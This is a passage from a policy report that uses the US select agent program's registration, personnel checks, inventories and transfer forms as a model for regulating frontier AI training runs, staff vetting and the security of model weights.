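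- giving an agent resistance to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and it could make the disease harder to control (for plant pathogens, resistance to chemicals counts too);
- making DNA that contains the genes for an extremely potent toxin, defined as one with a median lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight;
- creating the hybrids of the two SARS viruses that the CDC listed in 2021.

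The program received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. Each involved using engineered DNA to produce botulinum neurotoxin, the only listed toxin potent enough to meet the second definition. Two requests a year is a light load for the reviewers, but the annual figure isn't enough to tell whether the rule discourages dangerous work, few scientists want to do it, or the categories are narrow.

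The program is concerned about more experiments than the restricted categories cover. In the attachment on genetic modification, an applicant must disclose any experiment that would make an agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or infect new hosts. Many of these experiments are not restricted, so the program considers them as part of its ordinary review. An applicant who isn't sure whether an experiment will have such an effect must answer "yes" and explain.

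That instruction would be useful in AI, where developers are often unsure what a model will be able to do. A law could also copy the two levels of control by requiring notice of every large training run and approval for a few defined kinds, such as training a model specifically to design pathogens. The definitions would have to be as concrete as the toxin's lethal dose, or developers would argue about whether they applied.

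### What AI developers have had to file

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the closest the US has come to requiring notice of planned training. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require companies to report current and planned training of models above the threshold. Companies also had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

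In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. A company would have notified the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. This process resembles the start of a select agent application, in which a short email leads to a long form, except that no inspection or certificate would have followed. The bureau expected the thresholds to cover at most 15 companies, but it never finished the rule.

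The EU's two-week notice is narrower. It must include the information needed to show that the model has met or will meet the threshold. Because companies plan their computing in advance, a developer may have to send the notice before training is finished. The developer must also keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training data and intended tasks. This documentation covers much more than the notice, but the developer has to give it to the Commission's AI Office only on request.

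New York's amended RAISE Act instead registers companies. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, mainly covering its identity, owners and contact details. California's SB 53 has no register, but it requires developers to publish information about a model when they release it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a federal register similar to New York's. Section 4(k) would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it had filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement has four parts:

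- the company's legal identity and every name it does business under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each US office;
- its major owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent now or in the past five years, and for a public company only those with at least 50 percent;
- a first, second and third point of contact.

The company would renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transferred ownership of a model or the information changed materially. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed, without the contact details.

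Section 4 has no approval step, so the ban on developing models without a statement is not a licence requirement. A developer that files truthfully and pays has complied, and the department has no grounds in that section to turn it away. Newcomers have 90 days to file after first qualifying as large. A company that qualified on the first day of the 116-day run described earlier would not have to file until the run was more than three-quarters complete.

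The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, which is under 3 percent of the estimated $140 million cost of that run. Section 4 also has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court might have to decide whether that also applies to a missing statement.

The larger weakness is that the register does not list models. A laboratory states which agent it wants and what it plans to do with it in its first email to the select agent program, but the disclosure statement has no equivalent of either. The bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model, but nothing in section 4 requires the company to report a planned run. The department would usually first learn about a particular model from the report a developer publishes on or before release. It might learn something earlier from the summaries of the risks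 from internal use that large developers must send, normally every three months.

The bill would require more information about ownership than Form 1 does. The select agent program generally requires a private company to identify anyone who owns at least half of it, along with the managers responsible for its select agents. The bill's 5 percent threshold would show the government much more about who has invested in a frontier developer, including foreign investors. A public list of registered companies would be a modest improvement on having none. But the government could find most of the remaining information on the company's website.

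### What a notice of a training run could contain

Researchers who have proposed AI registries want them to cover models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for developers to make confidential disclosures about their large models to the government, so that officials could learn what exists before deciding how to regulate it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, in *AI Model Registries* (2024), recommended recording each model's architecture, size, training compute and training data. They would enforce registration mainly by requiring other businesses to check that a model was registered before dealing with it. The 1995 plague order shows the value of such a check, since the supplier shipped the vials to a laboratory that did not exist.

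Form 1 could be a model for the rest of the design. The table below adapts its main fields to a planned training run and compares them with the EU, California and New York laws and the July FRONTIER Act.

| What a laboratory files on Form 1 | Equivalent in a notice of a planned training run | Closest current or proposed AI requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Institution, addresses and owners | Developer, affiliates and owners | New York and FRONTIER Act disclosure statements |
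| Responsible Official with authority to bind the institution | Named executive with authority to stop the run | Points of contact, with no stated authority |
| Certification that emergency plans exist and staff rehearse them | Signed statement that the developer has rehearsed its response to stolen weights or loss of control | Published safety frameworks describe the response; no signed statement about rehearsals |
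| Agents and strains | Name of the project and any earlier model it builds on | None before training |
| Maximum quantity grown at one time | Planned training compute, with start and finish dates | EU notice covers whether compute will pass the threshold |
| Everyone with access | Staff and contractors able to copy or alter the weights | None |
| Threats, insider risks and computer security | The same, for the systems that hold the weights | Published frameworks describe the protection of weights in general terms |
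| Buildings, rooms and floor plans | Data centers, cloud providers and places where copies of the weights are stored | None; Executive Order 14110 covered large clusters |
| Work objectives | Intended capabilities, training methods and planned safety tests | None before training; developers describe intended uses at release |
| Experiments that could make an agent more harmful | Dangerous capabilities that may exceed those of earlier models, with "unsure" counted as yes | None before training; risk assessments at release |
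| Amendments | Changes to the plan during the run | None during training |
| Proof of destruction or transfer on withdrawal | Record of what happened to the weights of a retired model | None |

Current laws therefore cover AI companies fairly well but hardly cover individual training runs. They do not require developers to state a model's intended capabilities in advance, or to report which sites they will use, who has access to the weights, or when their plans change. EU officials could obtain some of this information by requesting a developer's technical documentation, but they would need to know what to ask for.

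Of the missing fields, the sites are easy to list and would help officials respond to a theft, but a list of everyone with access to the weights is harder to justify for a simple notice. The select agent program collects names because the FBI checks each person, and no AI law here provides for such checks. The list would also help a foreign intelligence service find people to bribe. A better rule might require the developer to keep the list and produce it after an incident, as the EU does with technical documentation.

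The field for intended capabilities would be the most useful and the hardest to fill in. A scientist who grows plague bacteria knows roughly what will be in the dish, but an AI developer cannot reliably predict everything a new model will be able to do. Developers can use smaller training runs to predict some general measures of performance, but not always particular skills. Requiring an accurate forecast would therefore encourage vague answers or punish honest mistakes.

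Laboratories mainly describe aims and methods in their work objectives, and it would be more realistic to ask AI developers for the same. A developer could provide this before training begins. By then it knows whether it has bought a large collection of virology data or built thousands of practice exercises in breaking into computer systems, and which dangerous abilities it plans to test for and when. At release, officials could compare the plan with the published test results and ask about any large difference.

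For the earlier example of a model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of training data, the developer would file a planned total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the dates and data centers, and a work objective such as "general-purpose model with additional training in software engineering". Halfway through, it might decide to use 60 trillion tokens, raising the total to 1.8 × 10^26, and to add the exercises in breaking into computers. The larger dataset would change the amount of training, but the exercises would change the purpose of the work and matter more to a government worried about cyberattacks, even if they used very little compute.

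The select agent program would make a laboratory wait for approval of a change like that, and a similar wait would be expensive during a training run. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 25,000 idle chips cost $1.2 million a day, so a 30-day review would cost $36 million. Developers could use the chips for other work during the review, but they would still have a strong reason to write their original plans so broadly that nothing counted as a change. Letting an amendment take effect when the developer files it would remove most of that incentive.

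The government would still have to define which changes count. Engineers constantly adjust a long training run, and if developers had to report every adjustment, officials would struggle to find the important ones. The government could start from the program's distinction between automatic updates and amendments that need review. A developer could update contacts and minor technical details without explanation, but send a short explanation within a few days if it added a new category of dangerous training, moved the weights to another site or exceeded its planned compute by, say, 25 percent. If 15 developers filed changes as often as registered laboratories do, officials would receive about 63 a year.

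## How people are cleared to handle select agents

The FBI checks people who want access to select agents through a *security risk assessment*, which is similar to a security clearance but much narrower. It searches records for anything on a short list of legal bars to access and does not try to judge whether the person is trustworthy.

### The FBI's check

Under the regulation, a person has access to an agent if they can carry, use or handle it, or could get hold of it. A technician with a key to the freezer therefore needs approval even if she never opens it. Cleaners and repair workers don't need approval if an approved person escorts them the whole time. The Responsible Official, any alternates and nongovernmental institutions themselves also need an assessment.

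After the program issues an identification number, the applicant sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI. The form asks for personal details and whether any of the legal bars apply. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records, among others. The search is electronic and doesn't include interviews with the applicant's neighbours or former colleagues, which may be part of the investigation for a high-level security clearance. The group sends its findings to the program, which decides whether to grant access.

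Most of the grounds for barring someone come from the USA PATRIOT Act's definition of a restricted person, which closely follows the federal list of people who may not own guns. The table lists the main grounds alongside the refusals the Federal Select Agent Program reported for 2024.

| Ground for refusal | People refused in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Being in the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| A conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
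| Unlawful use of a controlled substance | 3 |
| An indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| A formal ruling of mental incapacity or dangerousness, or commitment to a mental institution | 1 |
| Being a fugitive from justice | 0 |
| A dishonorable discharge from the armed forces | 0 |
| Citizenship of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, without US permanent residence | 0 |

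Under grounds added by the 2002 act, the program can limit or deny access if a federal agency reasonably suspects someone of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power.

An approval lasts three years, down from five before the 2012 regulations. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 access approvals, because some worked at several sites under a single FBI check.

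Anyone the program refuses can appeal in writing. Four people did so in 2024 and none succeeded. The law makes success unlikely because an applicant can win by showing that the FBI confused him with someone else, but not by showing that his conviction was 30 years ago and had nothing to do with biology. A National Research Council committee recommended in 2009 that the government keep the check but let appeals take such circumstances into account.

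### What 18 refusals can show

In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, equal to about 0.4 percent of the approvals. The rate for newcomers was probably higher, because the approvals include renewals for people who had passed before and extra approvals for people working at a second site. With 8,902 people on three-year approvals, about 3,000 would come up for renewal in an average year, leaving roughly 1,200 approvals for newcomers and extra sites. If all 18 restricted persons were newcomers, they would equal about 1.5 percent of that group.

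Even the higher figure is little evidence of whether the check works. The form asks about the legal bars, so an applicant with a conviction knows he'll fail before he sends it, and a laboratory that knows the rules won't put him forward. The program has no count of these people. A low refusal rate could mean that the check deters nearly everyone it should, or that hardly anyone with a serious conviction wants to work with select agents. The number of restricted persons has stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015, which fits both explanations.

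Immigration status, past convictions and drug use accounted for 16 of the 18 refusals, and none was over a link to terrorism. The count may leave out people refused on suspicion under the 2002 act, since the statute doesn't class them as restricted persons. In the published figures, though, the FBI is mostly finding people with ordinary legal problems. Some of them may well be risky to employ around dangerous pathogens, but nothing in the figures suggests that the check has stopped an attack.

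### Bruce Ivins and the limits of a records check

The strongest evidence against relying on records is the case of Bruce Ivins, the Army anthrax researcher whom the FBI named as the sender of the 2001 letters. The security risk assessment did not exist when the letters were mailed, but it would have made little difference. Ivins was an American citizen with no criminal convictions. After the assessments began in 2003, he kept working with anthrax for years, and he had to pass one to do so lawfully. He had also helped the FBI analyse the letters.

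He also had a long history of psychiatric problems. Outpatient treatment does not bar anyone from access, and an FBI records search would not normally reveal it. In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts, whom a federal judge had allowed to see his medical records, concluded that this history would have disqualified him from a security clearance had the Army known about it. The panel's report is the best argument for a more intrusive check, because it suggests that anyone who looked would have found the warning signs. But the panel studied one man after the FBI had accused him, and did not examine how many harmless scientists had similar histories.

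Part of the evidence against Ivins is disputed. Investigators traced the spores in the letters to a flask in his care, mainly through genetic mutations found in both. In February 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with that origin but did not prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated its strength. It also concluded that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The committee did not consider the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

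Whether or not he did it, the FBI's records check can find only what courts, police and immigration officers have already written down. A scientist who becomes angry, desperate or open to bribery after ten years in the job usually has no such record, and may pass every renewal.

### Continuing checks for Tier 1 agents

After Ivins's death, the government considered extending a *personnel reliability program* to every laboratory with select agents. The Army already had one, modelled on those for people who handle nuclear weapons. In these programs, supervisors and medical staff review an employee's health, finances and behaviour, and can withdraw access immediately. Because Ivins had worked under the Army's program, critics could argue that the approach had already failed, though supporters could blame poor execution.

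In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the federal government, opposed a national program. It found little evidence that such programs could predict who would misuse the agents, and it worried that intrusive rules would drive good scientists out of the field. The board thought institutions could improve by hiring more carefully and encouraging staff to raise concerns about colleagues.

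Some arithmetic supports the board's doubts about prediction. Suppose that two of the 8,902 approved people intend to misuse an agent, and that a psychological screen catches 90 percent of such people while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. Both numbers are generous to the screen. The share of flagged people who are dangerous would be:

(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 8,900 × 0.05) = 1.8 / 446.8 ≈ 0.4 percent

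The screen would flag about 247 harmless scientists for every dangerous one. That might be acceptable if a flag led to a private conversation, but it would do serious harm if flagged scientists lost their careers.

As a middle course, the 2012 regulations require laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Laboratories must have procedures for staff to report changes in their own circumstances or worrying behaviour by colleagues, and must train people to use these procedures. The Responsible Official must coordinate with the institution's safety and security staff. Each laboratory decides what makes someone unsuitable, so two universities can reach different conclusions about the same person.

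These duties applied to 119 registered entities in 2024, or 52 percent of the total, including all eight with laboratories at biosafety level 4. The Federal Select Agent Program does not publish how many people these entities turn away or remove, which is a serious gap because suitability monitoring is the only part of the system designed to catch someone like Ivins. The program sent 14 security matters to the FBI in 2024. One concerned a former employee associated with a loss, but a single case without details is not enough to judge whether monitoring works.

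### The charges at Rocky Mountain Laboratories

A 2026 criminal case raises the question of what a laboratory should do when someone it trusts comes under suspicion. Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) facility in Hamilton, Montana, studies Ebola virus, a Tier 1 agent, among other dangerous pathogens. On June 2, federal prosecutors announced charges against Vincent Munster, the Dutch head of its virus ecology section, and Claude Kwe, a research fellow from Cameroon. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, says in *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health* that the two arrived at Detroit's airport on January 25 from the Republic of Congo, which had an outbreak of mpox, the disease caused by monkeypox virus. They allegedly told customs officers that a large black case held diagnostics and testing equipment, when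 it held 113 vials in foam coolers.

The FBI had tested 20 of the vials by the time of the complaint. Seventeen contained deactivated monkeypox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two contained only human DNA. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to smuggle and with making false statements. A grand jury indicted them on August 20, according to *2 NIH Researchers Indicted for Smuggling Mpox DNA Samples into U.S*, from the advocacy outlet tdefender. Both men are presumed innocent.

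The connection to the select agent rules is weaker than the headlines implied. According to Drew's *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with ‘smuggling’ virus*, thirteen of the samples were the regulated clade I, but the charging documents called the material inactivated and non-infectious. Inactivated virus is generally exempt, although the program has rules about how a laboratory proves inactivation. Neither charge is for unlawful possession of a select agent. In Houghton's *Montana scientists, others, fear federal campaign against them*, a dozen scientists said that any offence seemed to be over paperwork and had posed no threat to the public.

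Prosecutors disagree about how serious the alleged conduct was. A false statement to customs officers by someone with access to Ebola virus would matter even if the vials were harmless, because the program depends on laboratories reporting honestly what they hold. But if the conduct happened, no records check could have predicted it, since Munster had worked for the NIH since 2009 and was widely published.

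The timing shows a gap in the statute. An indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison makes someone a restricted person, and the charges here carry up to five years. A detention at an airport, an FBI investigation or a criminal complaint does not. For the almost seven months between the stop in Detroit and the indictment, the decision about access fell to the laboratory and the program. An associate director of the laboratory told a county health board in July that the NIH had suspended both men and barred them from the campus.

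What happened before then is disputed. According to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review Months After Congress Raised Pathogen Security* (2026), a whistleblower has alleged that the men kept their access to the maximum-containment laboratory after the detention. The allegation is unproven, and Dowd (2026) cautioned in *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny* that several online claims about the laboratory remained unverified.

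Montana Senator Tim Sheehy had already asked the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, in a letter of May 26, to examine background checks and clearance at the laboratory and the NIH's rules for employees under investigation (Office of Senator Sheehy, 2026). The inspector general has since opened a review of employee vetting there, according to the Bureaucracy Times, a small news site. The office knows the criminal case well because its agents helped investigate it, and it posted the charges on its website in *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health* (HHS-OIG, 2026). Neither the charges nor the opening of a review is a finding of wrongdoing. The review would be most useful if it produced a rule for the months between suspicion and indictment, when a laboratory has reason to worry but the law does not yet require it to act.

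### Clearing staff at AI developers

An AI developer has the same problem with insiders. Someone with certain permissions could copy a model's weights for a foreign government, or weaken the safeguards that stop the model from helping a user make a weapon. A developer may employ thousands of people, but it can restrict these permissions to far fewer. The select agent program's definition of access would be a good starting point because it covers anyone able to get hold of the material, which at an AI developer would include the administrators who control other people's permissions. The escort rule could cover outside technicians who repair the computers.

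None of the AI measures compared earlier (the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act) requires the government to clear these people. A large developer could describe staff vetting in the safety framework that California or New York requires it to publish. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by listing background checks among the security measures for employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. But employers arrange those checks, and the code doesn't give them access to government intelligence.

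Access to government records is the main thing a public program could add. A company can already hire a commercial firm to confirm a candidate's degrees and search court records, but that firm can't see whether an intelligence agency suspects the candidate of working for a foreign state. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND report based on interviews and seven security regimes in other American industries, suggests expanding AI developers' access to government personnel vetting. It lists this among its voluntary options, which would burden companies least but also improve security least. Its strictest option, mandatory security standards, would protect better against foreign governments but burden the industry more.

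Congress should not copy the restricted-person list to screen AI workers. Regardless of their conduct, it would exclude a San Francisco engineer who uses cannabis legally under California law but illegally under federal law, and an Iranian graduate on a work visa, but not a Chinese citizen on the same visa, since China isn't on the State Department's terrorism list, or an American with large gambling debts. Barring all Chinese citizens would be worse, because American AI companies depend heavily on researchers born in China, nearly all of whom are presumably loyal to their employers. The 2002 act's ground for denying access to agents of a foreign power fits the threat better, but it often rests on secret information, which makes mistakes hard for applicants to contest.

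These drawbacks are easier to justify when few people are screened. In a group of 200 employees, a screen that wrongly flagged 5 percent would produce ten false alarms, which a developer could review individually. The developer could move flagged employees to other work during the review without dismissing them. A larger program would slow hiring in a field where companies compete fiercely for staff, and would push some foreign researchers to take jobs abroad.

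Clearance could also turn notification into licensing by accident. If nobody may access the weights without government approval, officials can stop a training run by leaving applications unanswered. A hostile administration might do so deliberately, and the virus researchers who spoke to Houghton already fear a political campaign against their field. A law could guard against this by letting an employee start work if the government hasn't objected within, say, 30 days. It could also give anyone who is denied clearance a hearing before an independent reviewer who can weigh the circumstances.

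Even with these protections, a developer that relied on clearance alone would repeat the mistake of the early select agent program. A government check is most likely to catch a recruit whom an intelligence agency already suspects. It would probably miss a trusted engineer who later changes his mind, so the developer would still need colleagues willing to report concerns and a rule for suspending a person's access before any charges are filed.

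## How vials are tracked and whether model weights could be

The select agent program also tracks the material itself. Each laboratory keeps an inventory of what it holds, and a government form covers each shipment between institutions. These records work reasonably well for material that people know they have and know is dangerous. The worst failures involved vials that scientists had forgotten or wrongly believed to be harmless.

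### What a laboratory writes down

The regulation in the eCFR requires laboratories to keep a current inventory of every select agent in long-term storage, such as a freezer. An entry for plague bacteria, for example, gives the strain, the number of vials acquired, the date and source of the acquisition, and the room and freezer that hold them. When someone takes a vial out, the laboratory must record who took it, when and why, and whether they returned it. Toxin inventories also give the current amount, in units such as milligrams. The laboratory must log everyone who enters the rooms, explain any discrepancy in writing and keep its records for three years.

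A laboratory must count the affected agents in storage when it moves a collection, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. The regulation doesn't set a fixed interval for these counts, so an error in the record of an unused vial can last for years.

Most known discrepancies are clerical. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program attributed eight to record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using or destroying a sample, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth case. Bad records can still have legal consequences, and the only entity the program referred for possible fines that year had broken the inventory and records rules.

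### Sending a vial to another laboratory

When the state university in the earlier example requests plague bacteria from another laboratory, the transfer needs approval through APHIS/CDC Form 2. The program checks that the university's certificate covers plague and that the sender is registered for it, qualifies for an exemption or is importing it lawfully. The approval lasts 30 days and lapses immediately if the facts supporting it change.

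Someone with FBI clearance must pack the vials. The receiving university has two business days after delivery to return the completed form. If the package is more than 48 hours late, or so damaged that it may have leaked, the university must alert the program immediately. Because the recipient also reports to the program, the program should learn of a missing package within days.

These checks would have stopped Larry Wayne Harris's plague order in 1995. Federal sales of used laboratory equipment have no comparable check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used fake identities to acquire four pieces of equipment that experts considered a biosecurity risk, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. The equipment came from the parent departments of the CDC and APHIS. Those departments sold 1,316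 pieces from 2022 through 2025 without assessing the biosecurity risk.

The program approved 231 transfers in 2024, about one for each registered entity. Laboratories cancelled 47 of them and had not shipped three by the end of the year. They completed 188 transfers, including seven that the program had approved in 2023.

Unregistered senders accounted for 75 of the approvals, or 32 percent. Of these, 53 were imports and 22 came from laboratories that had found a select agent in a diagnostic sample. A hospital laboratory can't know in advance that a patient's blood contains plague bacteria. Once it finds out, it must notify the program and then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. Unregistered laboratories filed roughly 360 reports of such findings in 2024, so they presumably destroyed most of the samples.

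### Live anthrax shipped as dead

Form 2 applies only if the sender knows the material is a live select agent. The rules do not cover dead bacteria, which laboratories often want to develop tests because staff can handle them without heavy protection. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, killed anthrax spores with gamma radiation and supplied them to other laboratories for this purpose.

In May 2015 a Maryland company grew live anthrax from one of Dugway's supposedly dead samples. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade. The spores had reached nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad, some of which got them from other recipients, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The Pentagon tested 33 batches still in Dugway's stock and found live spores in 17.

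Dugway tested its spores after irradiating them, but the Pentagon's review found the tests inadequate. Staff tested small samples, which could easily miss a few survivors, and tested them soon after irradiation, when damaged spores might not yet have recovered enough to grow. The review also found that scientists had no agreed standard for how much radiation to use or how to confirm it had worked.

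The CDC had made a similar mistake a year earlier. In June 2014 scientists at one of its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical, checked a sample for growth after 24 hours and saw none. They sent the treated material to CDC laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax. A week later a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate still in the incubator. The CDC initially estimated that about 75 staff might have been exposed. Many took antibiotics as a precaution, and none became ill.

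In both cases the laboratory that wanted to send the material also decided it was dead. That decision removed the material from government tracking, so when the test was wrong, the records omitted live material. No official had a list of Dugway's recipients, and investigators had to trace them afterward, much as they had traced holders of the Ames strain in 2001.

In 2016 the GAO reported that nobody knew how often incomplete inactivation occurred. The program had identified 10 cases from 2003 through 2015, and the GAO found 11 more. The program's incident form did not ask laboratories to identify such cases, so officials could not easily count them or learn why they occurred.

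The CDC revised its rules on inactivation in a January final rule (Federal Register, 2017). A laboratory must now keep written descriptions of its inactivation method and its test for any surviving agent, with data showing that the method works. The lead scientist signs a certificate for the treated material, and a copy goes with any shipment. If the method fails, the Responsible Official must investigate and record how the laboratory responded.

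In January 2024 the CDC proposed further requirements in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*. Laboratories that chemically inactivate infected tissue would have to build in a safety margin, and certificates would also have to accompany material that moves within an institution. The certificates make it easier to trace a bad batch, but the program doesn't approve shipments of inactivated material in advance, so safety still depends mainly on the quality of the laboratory's own test.

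### Forgotten vials and Form 6

On July 1, 2014, staff clearing out a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland found boxes of vials in a cold room. Six vials were labeled as smallpox, and the CDC later grew live virus from two of them. The vials probably dated from the 1940s to the 1960s. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, are supposed to keep smallpox virus.

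US rules require a registered holder of smallpox to keep guards on duty at all times and to have four security barriers, including a perimeter fence. Anyone with unescorted access must have a Top Secret clearance. These measures didn't protect the vials in Maryland because nobody responsible for security knew they were there.

Such discoveries are fairly common. The CDC has counted at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that found select agents they weren't registered to have. Many of the samples belonged to scientists who had left without handing them over to anyone. Some had outdated names on their labels, and others came from projects that had ended decades before the rules existed.

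An inventory check cannot find these vials because they were never recorded. The CDC's proposal therefore defines a *loss* as the inability to account for an agent that a laboratory knows it has, and a *discovery* as finding one that it did not know it had. Laboratories would have to report discoveries immediately on a new form, APHIS/CDC Form 6, which would help officials understand how the material was forgotten.

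Form 6 is not yet available, so laboratories still report discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases. HHS (2024) issued the final rule that December, adopting the changes to the list but leaving the other proposals, including Form 6, for later. The CDC sought comments on the form again in September 2026, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary of the notice by the training company Learn Laws. The comment period closed on November 9.

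A better form may not fix the incentives. The CDC also wants to use Form 6 to assess violations, including unregistered possession, so a scientist who finds an old vial could avoid trouble by quietly sterilising it. Waiving penalties for anyone who promptly reports an honest discovery would encourage reporting, although the law would have to exclude people who had hidden the vial themselves.

### Why counting copies would not reveal a theft

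Inventories have a further weakness that matters even more for AI. Microbes multiply, so a thief doesn't need to take a whole vial. He could thaw one, remove a drop containing 1,000 bacteria and put the vial back. If the bacteria doubled every hour, after 20 hours he would have:

1,000 × 2^20 ≈ 1 billion bacteria

If someone took a sample from a vial, the inventory would still show the right number of vials. Counting can detect a missing container, but it is little help in determining how much of the organism exists.

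Stealing model weights doesn't even leave a container missing, because the thief copies the file and leaves the original unchanged. Developers also make many legitimate copies. The 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example would take up about one terabyte at two bytes per weight. If the developer ran it on 16,000 chips in groups of 16, with a full copy in each group's memory, it would have 1,000 copies in use at once. It would also have saved many intermediate versions during training. The number of copies would change whenever demand rose or a machine failed, so an official who received a monthly total would learn almost nothing about theft.

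The program's log of who enters each room is a better model for AI than its inventory. A developer could record every person and piece of software that opens the weights, every new copy outside the computer's temporary memory, and every transfer out of its approved systems. For each event, the log would show the time, the file and the destination. The developer would have to store the log where the administrators who control the weights couldn't alter it. Similarly, approved laboratory staff must report any sign that someone has tampered with inventory records.

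Model weights are large files, so outbound transfers are a good place to look for theft. The table shows how long it takes to send one terabyte at different speeds.

| Outbound connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Capping outbound traffic gives a developer more time to notice a theft of model weights, but the cap for the whole service must leave room for the model's answers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits a second. At that speed, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would need about three days to copy them, or less if the file were compressed. The tightest caps therefore belong on the systems that store the weights, with separate monitoring of the systems that answer users.

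Most of this information should stay with the developer. Officials couldn't usefully read millions of access records, and a central collection of them would be a target for spies. A law could require developers to keep the records for a fixed period, have an outside auditor test them, and hand over the relevant ones after an incident. Developers could also report weights found on an old server or a contractor's laptop, as laboratories would report forgotten vials on Form 6.

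### When weights go to another organization

Form 2 would be more useful for planned transfers of weights to another company, which are much rarer than internal copies. The sender and recipient could each file a short notice naming the model, the destination and the person responsible for security there. Both could include a *hash*, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that the same weights arrived. A hash can't identify a stolen copy that someone has altered, because changing a single weight produces a different code.

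Two leaks show why it matters who receives model weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers it approved case by case, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark. Marking each customer's copy can help a developer trace a leak but cannot recover the file.

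In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to many countries. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Requiring developers only to notify the government of transfers would be a much lighter burden, since they could proceed without a licence. Officials would still know which other organizations held the weights if one of them was broken into.

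### How well developers protect weights

Most of the public evidence on weight security comes from developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound traffic and a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. It designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop the most capable governments or every sophisticated insider. The announcement indicates what a developer considers practical, but outsiders can't tell from it how well the controls work.

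*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's systems and described five levels of security. It recommended keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. According to the report, the highest level, which could withstand the best-resourced government operations, was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

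Mitch and colleagues questioned whether voluntary commitments would be enough, since companies compete and take inconsistent approaches to security. Under their strictest option, developers would register models and submit security plans for government approval. Inspectors would visit, and government specialists would try to break into the developers' systems. These break-in attempts would test the defences directly, which a log cannot do, because a skilled intruder may leave no record.

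Current laws require much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a safety framework how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Developers choose the measures, so a weak framework may satisfy the law as long as the company follows it. Several of the laws and bills also require developers to report some weight thefts, but developers can report only thefts they detect.

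The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring "adequate" cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice includes an internal register of the devices and locations where unreleased weights are stored, and controls against copying them to unapproved devices. The register is the closest equivalent to a laboratory inventory in any of these measures. Developers keep it themselves and can use other methods that provide comparable security.

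### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which no inventory or transfer form can track them. Users can copy the weights, alter them and run them on computers with no connection to the developer. A hosting site may count downloads, but it can't count the copies people make afterwards. If the developer withdraws its file, the copies people have already downloaded remain.

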